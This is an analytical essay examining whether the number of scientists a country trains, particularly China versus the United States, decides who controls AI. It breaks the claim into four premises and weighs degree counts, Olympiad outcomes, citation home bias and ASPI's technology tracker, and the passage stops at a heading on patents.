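# Whether the distribution of scientific talent between nations decides who controls transformative technologies such as advanced AI

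## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Since the Second World War, officials, economists and business leaders have argued that a country's supply of scientists largely determines how rich and strong it will be. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and China. China has 1.4 billion people, its universities have improved quickly, and it trains more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country. Some people conclude from this that China will control AI and much of the economic and military power it may bring. The people who made the argument famous mostly made a narrower claim.

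### Who has made the argument

Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that directed wartime science and oversaw the atomic bomb project. In *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report to the president, Bush (1945) called the number of trained scientists "the real ceiling" on new knowledge and its uses. He estimated that the war had cost the country about 150,000 bachelor's graduates in science and technology, and that by 1955 it would be short of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees. Bush came closest to the modern claim when he warned that a nation that relies on others for its basic science "will be slow in its industrial progress" and will compete poorly for foreign markets, however skilled its mechanics (National Science Foundation, 2023).

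That warning is about slow industrial progress and lost exports. Elsewhere in the report, Bush also argued that defence depended on science, because better weapons needed new knowledge and the country could not count on its allies a second time to hold off an enemy while it caught up. But he did not predict that the country with the most scientists would control what other countries could do with its inventions, and he wanted most of the wartime research published. Just before the warning, he also recalled a case that counts against it, in which nineteenth-century Americans advanced the technical arts largely by building on European discoveries. He thought this would no longer work, partly because future applications would depend more on basic science and partly because Europe lay in ruins, though the second reason would hold only until Europe recovered.

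Sixty years after Bush, the economist Richard Freeman argued from the size of a population, which Bush had not done. In trade models of the time, rich countries invented new goods and poor countries made them later at lower wages. Freeman (2006), in *Does Globalization of the Scientific/Engineering Workforce Threaten U.S. Economic Leadership?*, described how a big enough country could compete in inventing new goods while still poor. He called this "human resource leapfrogging". For example, a country with 750 million workers that puts 1 percent of them into science and engineering has 7.5 million scientists and engineers. A country with 150 million workers must put in 5 percent to match it.

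Freeman set three conditions. First, the country must be populous enough to field a large technical workforce from a small share of its people. He thought only China and India could outnumber the United States this way. Second, research output must depend on how many scientists and engineers work on a problem. Third, the country must be able to turn the results into leading commercial products. He based the second condition on the reasoning that a firm or country with 2,000 engineers on a project will probably beat one with 1,000. He granted that organisation matters too, and that close ties between American universities and business gave the United States an edge there, but he speculated that "eventually numbers may dominate organization". His main fear was economic. He worried that high-technology industries would move and take their profits and good wages with them.

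By 2021 the worry was again mainly about national security. In *The Talent Competition*, a chapter of its final report to the American government, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States risked losing the contest for scientific talent for the first time in living memory. It saw only two ways to keep the lead: training more people at home, and attracting and keeping more from abroad. It also judged that other countries would find America's appeal to immigrants harder to match than its money or hardware.

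In the same report, the chapter *Technical Talent in Government* states much more bluntly that the AI competition "will not be won by the side with the best technology" but by the side with the best talent. This line is about government hiring, though out of context it looks like a forecast of which nation will win. The chapter deals with the shortage of technical staff in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and proposes faster recruitment, a reserve corps of technologists and a new academy for civil servants. The Commission's point was that a government without its own experts cannot judge what it is buying.

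Later that year, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021), a Harvard group led by the political scientist Graham Allison, wrote in *The Great Tech Rivalry* that China's long-run advantages in AI "begin with its population of 1.4 billion", which gives it a huge pool of talent and data, the largest home market and far more computer science graduates. They also listed two American advantages that they believed Beijing could not reproduce. Half of the world's AI "superstars" worked for American companies, and the United States could recruit from all 7.9 billion people on Earth, while China had to rely on its own population. They expected China to gain if the coming decade rewarded applying AI, and the United States to gain if it rewarded breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware.

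The best-known recent version comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI systems. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that about half the world's AI researchers are in China. Later that month he said that half of them come from China, and gave this as the reason the United States could "absolutely" fall behind (Chon, *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*, 2025). In December he told an audience in Washington that "50 percent of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" (transcript in CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). These statements describe three different groups, and only the first is limited to researchers working in China.

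Which country has more talent can depend on how researchers are counted. Suppose country A trains 100 researchers and country B trains 50, and that 40 of A's move to B while nobody leaves B. Measured by *country of origin*, which in talent studies usually means the country of a researcher's first degree, A leads by 100 to 50. Measured by where people work, B leads by 90 to 60. A's *retention rate*, the share of researchers originating there who now work there, is 60 percent, and its *net flow*, arrivals minus departures over the period, is minus 40. The gap between the two measures is smaller in real data. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, 57 percent of authors at one leading AI conference in 2025 had Chinese first degrees, and 41 percent worked in China.

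Huang has a commercial stake in how Washington sees China. When he spoke in December, American and Chinese rules were keeping Nvidia out of the Chinese market, and he wanted to get back in. He also concluded that the United States should stay a place where foreign students want to study and settle, which is at odds with a simple fear of Chinese numbers. Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, said much the same when he appeared with Huang in April 2026. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Khanna put the country's appeal to people from around the world first among its advantages in AI. So some people who believe talent matters most expect China to win, while others think talent explains why America is winning.

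### The argument in four premises

None of these people set the argument out in full. Put together from their separate claims, it has four premises:

1. Large countries, once their schools and laboratories are good, produce more leading scientists than small ones.
2. Those scientists stay, or others as good replace them.
3. More scientific talent brings the technological lead.
4. The technological lead brings control.

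If all four hold, large countries with strong and improving science will control the most important technologies, and China is the strongest candidate to rank first among those countries.

The premises do not have equal support. Freeman gave reasons for the first and the third. In Bush's report, the committee that advised him on finding talent gave another reason for the first. It argued that nobody can identify future leaders of science at the start, so a country has to train a broad base of able students and select from it repeatedly. That favours countries with a broad base, though it also favours small countries that school everyone well over large ones that do not.

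The second premise causes the most trouble for the argument. Allison and colleagues counted China's 1.4 billion people as an advantage for China and the world's 7.9 billion as an advantage for the United States, but these advantages cannot both count in full. If researchers stay at home, a country's own population limits its talent. The more they move, the more its attractiveness matters, and a mid-sized country where many people want to live can attract more researchers than a much larger one.

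The fourth premise gets the least argument. Bush tied science to trade and better weapons, and Freeman tied it mainly to trade and wages, but a country can have all of these without being able to deny a technology to others. Huang came closest to supplying a mechanism. He expected China's researchers, cut off from American suppliers, to build a complete set of their own chips, software and models, which China would then export. He argued that countries that built their services on it early would find it hard to switch, and cited the spread of 5G mobile networks from the Chinese firm Huawei as the precedent. This is a reason to expect China to gain influence over its customers, but whether that amounts to control depends on whether China could cut them off and whether they could find another supplier.

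The argument needs all four premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 41 percent (0.8 to the fourth power). If a premise fails, China might still come to control AI through its factories, its electricity supply or its rivals' errors. The conclusion would then be true, but the distribution of talent would not be the reason.

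### Talent, capacity, lead and control

*Scientific talent* means the researchers who are able to advance a field. Nobody can count them directly, so studies count people with papers at selective conferences, many citations or advanced degrees. Each of these measures misses some able people and includes some ordinary ones. *Scientific capacity* is a country's whole ability to do research, which includes universities, laboratories, equipment and funding as well as people. A physicist who drives a taxi is part of a country's talent but adds nothing to its capacity. Bush asked first for more trained men and women, and then separately for stronger universities and research institutes where they could work. *The Politics of Jobs*, an article on Freeman's work in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same distinction by comparing research to gold prospecting, where what counts is how many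 well-trained prospectors are out prospecting.

A *transformative technology* changes the economy or the balance of military power on a very large scale. A technology can be impressive without doing this. Freeman imagined a low-wage country such as China or India taking the lead in space exploration and putting the first human on Mars, and judged that this would barely affect the American economy. Losing the lead in an industry that employs many people and supplies the rest of the economy would affect it much more. AI is a candidate because it looks like a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses and improves, as with electricity.

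The *technological lead* means being first or best at making a technology. *Control* means the power to decide who may use it, for what and on what terms, and to deny it to others. Green energy shows that a country can have one without the other. According to Allison and colleagues, Americans had been the main inventors of new green technologies for two decades, yet by 2021 China was the largest maker, user and exporter of them, and accounted for 80 percent of the world's refining of battery raw materials. Refining is a fair example of a *chokepoint*, a step in a supply chain that so few actors hold that they can cut others off. The case also shows that "lead" is ambiguous, since the United States was first and China was best at making the technologies in quantity. Anyone who argues that talent brings the lead in the first sense, and that the lead in the second sense brings control, still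 has to show that the first kind of lead brings the second.

Controlling a technology also differs from growing rich from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that *diffusion*, the spread of an invention into wide use within a country, does more for long-run growth than inventing does. But in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), he accepts that measures of invention may be the right ones for questions about supply chains and military power. His argument against counting breakthroughs is therefore mainly about growth and does not automatically apply to control.

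For AI, these terms apply chiefly to *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Making one takes researchers, data, money and *compute*, the computing power used to train and run models. Researchers design the model and the training method, and run many smaller experiments to find out what works. They assemble huge amounts of text, computer code and images, along with practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. Thousands of specialised chips then run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the data and performs the tasks well. Money pays for the chips, electricity, buildings and salaries. Some developers keep the finished parameters to themselves. Others publish them as an *open-weight model*, which anyone with the hardware can run, and so give up much of their control over who uses it.

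Huang describes AI as having five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure (in which he includes capital), models and applications. He said researchers work mainly on the last two. He put China far ahead in energy and the United States "generations ahead" in chips and perhaps six months ahead in frontier models, and he thought that whoever applies the technology first and most will win. His remark about half the world's researchers is one part of this comparison. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who wrote the Carnegie study, likewise mean only the model layer when they call it "essentially a proxy competition for talent".

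### Three meanings of "decides"

The claim that talent decides who controls a technology could mean that talent is *necessary*, so that no country gets control without it. It could mean that talent is *sufficient*, so that the country with the most talent gets control whatever else it lacks. Or it could mean that talent is the *largest single cause*, so that other things matter too, but none as much.

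People switch between these claims without noticing. Bush's "ceiling" is a claim of necessity. It means that talent limits how far a country can go but isn't enough to get it there, which is why he also asked for laboratories and federal money. The Commission's line about hiring sounds like a claim of sufficiency. Freeman's remark about numbers and organisation is a guess about the largest cause over an unspecified period. A headline such as CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) fits any of the three.

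The claim that talent is necessary for control is the easiest to defend and the least interesting. Frontier AI needs able researchers, but it also needs electricity, and needing some researchers does not mean needing more than anyone else. If a few thousand excellent people are enough, several countries may have them, and any beyond that number may make no difference. The claim that talent is sufficient is easy to refute, since a single country with abundant talent and little control would disprove it. Most of the real disagreement is about whether talent is the largest cause, and that depends on which other causes it is compared with. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not, because both had it. Similarly, talent can be indispensable to AI and still explain little about who controls it, if the serious contenders all have plenty and differ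 much more in chips or capital.

### An exchange of researchers

A thought experiment helps to distinguish these. Suppose every AI researcher working in the United States changed places with every AI researcher working in China. The chips, data centres, money, firms, laws and finished models all stay where they are, and the researchers have no trouble with language or homesickness. (Many of those arriving in China would be returning to the country where they took their first degrees.) Would control of AI move with the researchers?

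If control would soon follow the researchers, then talent mostly determines who has it. If the lead in making models moved with the researchers but the power to grant or refuse access did not, the third premise would survive and the fourth would be in doubt. If neither moved, the advantage must lie in something that was not exchanged, unless the two groups of researchers were so alike that exchanging them changed nothing. Talent is a larger cause of control than chips and data centres only if exchanging the researchers would shift control further than exchanging the hardware and leaving the researchers at home.

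The answer may well depend on the period considered. In the first year, the newcomers have to work with the chips already there. Over ten or fifteen years, they might help design better ones, raise money and found firms. Huang assumes something like this when he forecasts that Chinese researchers will build a full set of technology of their own. The answer also depends on who counts as a researcher. If the exchange includes the engineers who design chips, part of the hardware advantage moves with them, and talent will seem more important than if only the people who train models had moved.

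Since both countries end up with thousands of able people, the exchange cannot show whether talent is necessary. A harsher test is a case in which one country's researchers leave and nobody replaces them. That country's government would still own its data centres and could still forbid the export of whatever it had. Although it could no longer improve the technology, it could keep running the models it already had, and it might keep a good deal of control for a while.

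## Does a larger population produce more leading scientists?

The first premise rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose ability is distributed the same way in every country, and one person in a million could do scientific work of the first rank. A country of 1.4 billion people, roughly the size of China or India, would have 1,400 such people, while a country of 340 million, roughly the size of the United States, would have 340. One in a million is a guess, but a different figure would change both totals in the same proportion and leave the ratio between them at about 4.1 to 1.

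Many of these people will never do any research, because they leave school early, attend a bad school or go into other work. A country's total should therefore include only the people it finds and trains. If the larger country finds and trains 20 percent of its potential scientists and the smaller one 90 percent, the totals become 280 and 306, so the smaller country has more. Both percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

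The smaller country's lead in this example is fragile because it already develops 90 percent of its talent, while the large country could still multiply its total by five. The large country overtakes it on reaching 22 percent. Beyond about 24 percent (340 divided by 1,400), the smaller country could not catch up from its own population even if it developed all of its talent.

For most of the twentieth century, population was a poor predictor of where leading scientists came from. *Evolution of National Nobel Prize Shares in the 20th Century* (2010) splits each shared prize among its winners and adds up the fractions by country of birth. By the end of the century, the United States had 99.58 prizes, Germany 62.58, the United Kingdom 50.33 and France 30.5. China and India each had more people than any of these countries throughout the century. Until shortly after the Second World War, Germany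 had more prizes than the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union combined in every year but one. The totals include the prizes for literature and peace, so they are only a rough guide to science. Still, the differences are far too large for population to explain, though they don't show how much talent the populous countries were losing.

### Talent that never reaches research

Some of the best evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils under 20. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, recording whether they later took a doctorate in mathematics and what they had published in the field by 2015. Everyone in a given year sits the same problems, so the scores can be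 used to compare teenage ability across countries.

Each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics and with 4.3 percent more citations. Gold medallists with such a doctorate were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants who got the same score in the same year but came from richer or poorer countries. Compared with contestants from high-income countries, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and about half as likely to earn one at a leading university. They also published 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations. The gap in papers was smaller for contestants from lower-middle-income countries,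 at about 19 percent, and upper-middle-income countries, at 8 percent. If a country loses less of its talent as it gets richer, that supports the first premise, because China is much richer now than when these contestants were at school.

Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why the gap exists. Pupils in poor countries may have trained harder for the contest, so that their scores overstate their talent, or they may have cared more about winning a university place than about mathematics. The researchers found no sign that medallists who did not become mathematicians had moved into other academic fields or visible jobs in industry, but some may be doing valuable work elsewhere.

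The loss within this group is also fairly modest. On the study's rough estimate, the contestants together would have produced 10 percent more papers and 17 percent more citations if those from poorer countries had matched those from rich ones. But these contestants had already been discovered, and the larger loss probably comes earlier. High-income countries had about 15 percent of the world's population but 64 percent of the gold medallists, so a person in a rich country was about ten times as likely to win gold as a person elsewhere. Part of that gap comes from the contest's rules, which allow China to send no more contestants than Norway.

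Rich countries lose talent too. Agarwal and Gaule cite a 2019 study of American inventors by Alex Bell and colleagues, which calls people "lost Einsteins" if they would probably have become inventors had they grown up around invention. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as children born in Alabama. Ability at school does not fully explain these gaps, because girls and poor children meet fewer inventors growing up than other children with the same mathematics scores.

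The tenfold gap provides a rough check on the 90 percent used in the arithmetic. Assuming ability is equal in rich and poor families, even if children in the richer half of the country all became inventors at the top rate, those in the poorer half would do so at a tenth of that rate, and the country would get only 55 percent of the inventors it could have. Inventors aren't the same as leading scientists, but 90 percent looks much too high. At 55 percent, the smaller country's total falls from 306 to 187, and the large country passes it by finding and training a little over 13 percent of its own talent.

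Growth economists take an optimistic view of this waste. Fewer than 10 million people in the world work full-time in research, or one or two in every thousand, so the world is far from running out of potential researchers. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. As those two countries and others develop, the number of researchers worldwide could grow threefold or even sevenfold. In a common growth model, living standards eventually rise with the cube root of the number of researchers, so these increases would raise them by about 44 and 91 percent.

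This supports the view that China and India could add a great many scientists, but the argument is about the whole world's income. Ideas cross borders in these models, so Americans gain from Chinese discoveries. The benefit also grows only with the cube root of the number of researchers, so seven times as many researchers yield less than twice the benefit. That is a reason to doubt that numbers alone would produce a commanding lead.

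### Degrees in China, India and the United States

Degree counts roughly show how far each country has got in training its people. The table gives doctorates in science and engineering from the US National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). The figures are for 2022, except India's, which are for 2021. The last column divides each count by the country's approximate population.

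| Country | Doctorates awarded | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 53,400 | 38 |
| United States | 44,700 | 130 |
| India | 22,500 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 16,000 | 240 |
| Germany | 14,000 | 170 |
| Brazil | 10,600 | 50 |
| France | 10,400 | 150 |
| South Korea | 8,600 | 170 |
| Japan | 6,500 | 52 |

China has more than four times as many people as the United States but awards only 1.2 times as many doctorates. Britain, Germany and France together have less than a sixth of China's population but award three-quarters as many doctorates. India has about as many people as China but awards fewer than half as many doctorates.

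China already awarded 1.39 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2011, according to *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF. The National Science Board reports that American universities awarded about 797,000 bachelor's degrees in those fields in 2023.

The comparison of doctorates depends heavily on which fields are counted. The National Science Board estimates that China overtook the United States in 2019. ITIF estimates that this happened in 2007, and it reports a much wider lead in 2022, when China awarded 50,970 doctorates and the United States 33,820. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Board includes psychology and the social sciences, in which American universities award more than 8,000 doctorates a year. In engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI, China awarded 30,000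 doctorates in 2022 and the United States awarded 15,000 in 2023, according to the Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026).

The American total also includes many people who grew up elsewhere. According to the National Science Board, citizens and permanent residents earned 27,010 science and engineering doctorates in 2023, and people on temporary visas earned 16,807. In computer science, visa holders earned more, 1,337 to 820. The total is therefore a better measure of what American universities produce than of what the American population produces. Citizens and permanent residents earn about 80 doctorates per million people. At that rate, China would award about 114,000 a year, more than twice its present number.

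These figures don't measure quality, and a university can award more doctorates by lowering its standards. But they do show that China has a lot of room to grow before the size of its population limits it, and India has even more.

### China's shrinking population

That population is now falling, however. In *Perspectives for a China Strategy*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2020) noted that China's working-age population had peaked in 2015 and cited a projection that over the following 15 years China's workforce would shrink by 9 percent while America's grew by 5 percent. Applied to the 1,400 and the 340, those changes would cut China's advantage from about 4.1 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1.

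Demographic decline limits China's supply of young scientists, but slowly. China could offset a 9 percent fall by raising its doctorate rate by a tenth, and the rate could rise by much more than that. The projection dates from 2018 and Chinese birth rates have dropped further since, so the later decline will be steeper than projected. But someone who finishes a doctorate at 28 in 2040 was born in 2012, before the steepest fall in births. Demography therefore gives little reason to expect a shortage of young Chinese scientists in the 2030s, though it gives more reason to doubt that a lead based on numbers would last through the second half of the century.

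### Lee Kuan Yew's reply

Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore, gave the best-known answer to the population argument. Joseph Nye recalled in a 2011 article that Lee had told him China could draw on 1.3 billion people, while the United States could draw on 7 billion and bring them together in a diverse and more creative culture (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Case for High-Skilled Immigration*, 2025). Allison and colleagues later made the same comparison.

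Lee gave his reasons in an address in Washington in October 2011, which Singapore's foreign ministry posted as *Speech by former MM Lee Kuan Yew* (2014). He argued that English makes the United States open to immigrants, while Chinese is "a high hurdle" for foreigners who might work in China. He also thought that America's mixture of peoples and rival universities produced more new ideas. This last point is a claim about how much each scientist achieves, and Lee offered little evidence for it. But in the same address he expected China to keep growing fast partly because of a large pool of talent in its west that it had not yet used.

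His main point requires adding the net inflow of leading scientists to the number that a country finds and trains. No country can count all 7 billion foreigners as part of its talent pool, because most of the talented ones never get trained, and most of those who are trained stay at home.

Suppose that the world outside China and the United States has 6.5 billion people and finds and trains 20 percent of its talent. That makes 1,300 leading scientists. Suppose also that the United States attracts the same share of these scientists as of China's, that nobody leaves the United States, and that China recruits no foreigners. Each scientist who moves from China to the United States changes the gap by two, because China loses one and the United States gains one. The table shows what share the United States would have to attract to have as many leading scientists as China. All the inputs are again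 illustrative.

| Share China finds and trains | China before migration | United States before migration | Share of foreign talent the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 280 | 306 | none |
| 50 percent | 700 | 306 | 15 percent |
| 90 percent | 1,260 | 306 | 25 percent |

Recruiting foreign talent can therefore make up for a very large difference in population, but the United States would need to attract a larger share of that talent as China improves. If China reached 50 percent and the United States attracted only 10 percent of foreign talent, China would lead by 630 to 506.

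The United States already depends on people born abroad, who made up 46 percent of its science and engineering workers with doctorates in 2023, according to the National Science Board. About three-quarters of those who earn such doctorates on temporary visas are still in the country five years later. Recruitment also came before home-grown success in Nobel Prizes. *Evolution of National Nobel Prize Shares in the 20th Century* shows American citizens taking the lead roughly a decade before people born in the United States did.

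Lee's forecast depends on the United States continuing to attract foreigners, and American law does little to help. Conversable Economist summarises a chapter by the immigration researcher Jeremy Neufeld, who calculates that only about 7 percent of green cards, which allow permanent residence, go to people on the basis of skills or job offers. Most employment-based green cards go to the workers' spouses and children. Indians in one category for people with advanced qualifications can expect to wait more than a century.

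Neufeld's main example is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who studied in the United States and went home when he could not get a green card. Huawei later used his work on error-correcting codes in 5G, and Neufeld concludes that American immigration policy "exported 5G to Shenzhen". That goes too far, because Huawei developed Arikan's research in China while he was in Turkey, and might well have done the same if he had stayed in America. The case is good evidence that the United States turned away a leading scientist, but weaker evidence that keeping him would have kept the technology in America.

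## What counts of papers and patents show about research capacity

Unlike degrees, papers and patents show some of what a country's scientists produce. Most carry a date and an institution's address, so researchers can count them by country and year. Nearly every count shows China rising very fast since 2000, but its current position relative to the United States is much less clear.

The table draws on four sources. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, covers papers and patents in AI. NBER's *China’s Rise in Global Research* (2026) summarises a study by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao of 44 million papers in many fields. In *Paper tiger* (2025), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay counted citations to articles in 461 leading science journals. The chemistry figures come from the Nature Index, a database of papers in selective journals,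 as reported by Yue and Guo (2026) in *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The last column divides China's figure by the American one.

| Measure | Source | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, 2022 | NBER | 32% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Chemistry papers in selective journals, 2025 | Yue and Guo | 53% | 15% | 3.5 |
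| Citations to articles in leading journals, 2000–2021 | Qiu and colleagues | 16.9 million | 81 million | 0.2 |
| AI papers, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.1 |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | Stanford HAI | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.6 |

Depending on the measure, China's count of papers or patents ranges from a fifth of America's to six times as many. Part of this spread arises because some figures cover a single year and others a whole decade. The rest arises because the measures count different things and divide credit differently.

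### Counting papers

A plain count gives a trivial paper the same weight as a major one, and its accuracy depends on the database. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI publications for 2024, but 39.3 percent had no known country because institutional affiliations were missing or incomplete. Excluding those papers, China's share would be about 29 percent and America's about 12. The ratio between the two would hold only if the unlabelled papers came from the two countries in the same proportion as the rest, which nobody knows. The share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, the same year the American share fell by 3 percentage points, so missing labels may explain some of that fall.

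Counts also depend on how they credit joint papers. Suppose two authors in the United States and one in China write a paper together. Stanford HAI credits each country with one full paper. The Nature Index's main measure, which it calls Share, gives the United States two-thirds of a paper and China one-third. Full credit favours countries that collaborate a lot, and it makes the totals add up to more than the number of papers. In the 2024 list of the 100 most-cited AI papers, the ten leading places have 155 credits. Hong Kong is counted separately from mainland China, with 15 credits to the mainland's 41. The two figures can't be added to get a number of papers, because some papers will have authors in both places.

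Nagaraj and Yao found similar trends after removing every paper with authors in more than one region, so generous credit for joint work does not explain China's rise.

Incentives to publish could explain some of China's large share of papers. In 2022, China had 18 percent of the researchers in Nagaraj and Yao's data but produced 32 percent of the papers. Its researchers may be unusually productive, or they may have stronger reasons to get more papers out of the same amount of work. Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, favours the second explanation in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (2023). She argues that Beijing funded its leading universities on a model driven by rankings, which pushed researchers towards quick results and away from slow, risky questions. She also thinks they advanced largely by imitating and building on Western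 work, a method that stops working at the frontier.

Zhang's argument is strongest against plain counts, because a scientist under pressure can write more papers but can't as easily get selective journals to accept them or strangers to cite them.

### The most-cited AI papers

Counting only the most-cited papers removes most of the trivial ones. The United States had 64 of the top 100 AI papers in 2021, then 58, 50 and 46 in the next three years. China had 33, 34, 34 and 41 over the same period. Most of the American decline had happened by 2023, when China had gained only one paper. Nearly all of China's gain came in 2024, the year whose counts are least settled because its papers have had the least time to collect citations. Australia went from 2 papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024, which suggests that a country's share of a list of 100 can change a lot in a year.

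The list also leaves out more and more of the work that matters for frontier models. Papers from industry fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024, although companies made more than 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most demanding models or the data behind them. Methods that a company keeps secret add nothing to its country's count. All three companies are American, so the list probably understates American AI capacity more than Chinese.

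### Citations from home

Researchers everywhere cite their compatriots more than their country's share of the world's papers would predict. If nationality made no difference, a country that wrote a fifth of the world's papers would supply about a fifth of the citations to its own work. Qiu and colleagues define *home bias* as the share of a country's citations that come from home, minus its share of the world's papers. China's home bias is 42.3 percentage points (57.2 minus 14.9), the largest of any major country, and that of the United States is 15.9 points (37.1 minus 21.2). Distance and language do not account for the gap. Nagaraj and Yao found much the same with different data, in which between 58 and 68 percent of citations to Chinese papers came from other Chinese papers, even for breakthrough work.

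Qiu and colleagues then used a formula to discount the excess home citations. This cut China's total from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million and America's from 81 million to about 68 million, and China dropped from second place to fourth, behind Britain and Germany. They also found some evidence that part of the excess is undeserved. In countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on related topics.

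China's fourth place is based on the total for 2000 to 2021, which understates its current position. Over those years, its share of articles in the 461 journals rose from 1.1 to 25.8 percent, and its share in computer science rose from 2.4 to 42.5 percent.

The correction may also go too far, because it gives more weight to foreign citations, which have their own bias. An earlier study of chemistry by the same three economists, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants* (2022), found that Chinese papers received half as many American citations as papers from other countries. Qiu and colleagues still found a gap of 28 percent after they controlled for the quality of the research. If Americans overlook good Chinese chemistry, a ranking that relies on their citations will undervalue it. The true position is probably between the raw ranking and the adjusted one.

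### Selective journals

Counting papers in journals that reject most submissions provides a check that does not depend on who cites whom. Nagaraj and Yao found that the American share of papers in the top 5 percent of journals fell from about 60 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in 2022. The NBER summary gives several figures for China's share, from 28 to 35 percent, all higher than the American share.

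SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy, covers a narrower set of elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, along with a few general ones. The share of papers with at least one author based in China rose from about 4 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2022. It reached nearly half in chemistry, but grew much more slowly in physics and slowest in the life sciences. Because one author in China is enough for a paper to count, the 27 percent figure overstates how much of the work took place there. But over the same period, the share of all citations in these fields that went to Chinese scientists working in China rose from about 2 percent to 25 percent. Home bias would account for some of that rise, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

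The most recent figures come from the 2026 Nature Index, which covers 177 journals and one conference. According to Nature Asia's *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), China's output rose by 22.4 percent between 2024 and 2025, while American output rose by 4.2 percent. Nine of the ten leading institutions are Chinese, but the United States still leads in health and social sciences.

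The Nature Index's editors added 33 journals and conferences this year, so the new totals can't be compared directly with the old ones. On the previous list, China's Share for 2024 was 32,122, according to *Data released in this year's independent Nature Index Research Leaders tables* (2025). The US Share was 22,083, according to a Nature Index article that the Ukrainian institute UkrINTEI reposted. China had first overtaken the United States a year earlier.

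Overall rankings of this kind depend on the mix of journals. A list with more chemistry favours China, and one with more medicine favours the United States. The Nature Index also provides little information about AI research, because it includes only one conference and AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences.

### The Australian technology tracker

The count that politicians quote most comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. Its Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in 74 technologies, from batteries to quantum computing. In the newest update, The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reports that China led in 69 of them from 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the update a year earlier. One of the three it gained was natural language processing, the field behind chatbots.

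According to ASPI's *Methodology* (2024), the tracker's staff use search terms to collect papers on each technology from a large database. They keep the most-cited tenth of each year's papers. They divide credit for each paper equally among its authors, then divide each author's share among that author's institutions. So if one of five authors works at two universities, each university gets a tenth of the credit. A country's score is its share of the total credit over five years.

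ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk as high if the leading country has at least three times the score of the next and at least eight of the ten best institutions. ASPI (2023) credited China with 73.3 percent of the leading papers on detecting and tracking hypersonic missiles, compared with 14.1 percent for the runner-up, and with nine of the ten best institutions. The latest update gives 41 technologies a high rating, including machine learning.

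Critics mostly accept the count but dispute what it measures. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025, Nature) quotes David Lin, a technology strategist in Virginia, on advanced aircraft engines. China ranks first in research on them, yet its engines still fall short of the best American and European ones in performance, reliability and durability. A country may even publish a lot on a technology because it is behind and trying to catch up. ASPI largely concedes the point. Its commentary site, The Strategist, describes the tracker as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future level in a technology, not its present one.

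Home bias is a problem here too. Wang Yanbo, who studies science policy at the University of Hong Kong, told Nature that the method may favour countries with many researchers, since those researchers tend to cite each other. Some of the tracker's odder results are consistent with this explanation. Iran ranks above the United States in smart materials and biofuels, and India ranks second in 16 of the technologies that China leads. After China, Iran and India have the largest home bias that Qiu and colleagues measured. This is a reason not to read the rankings as measures of technical skill, though it does not prove that home citations produced them.

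Asia Times quotes several Chinese commentators who accuse ASPI of promoting a "China threat" to justify military spending. ASPI may well have that motive, but it can't explain why American economists and a scientific publisher, using other data, also find that China has risen.

### Patents

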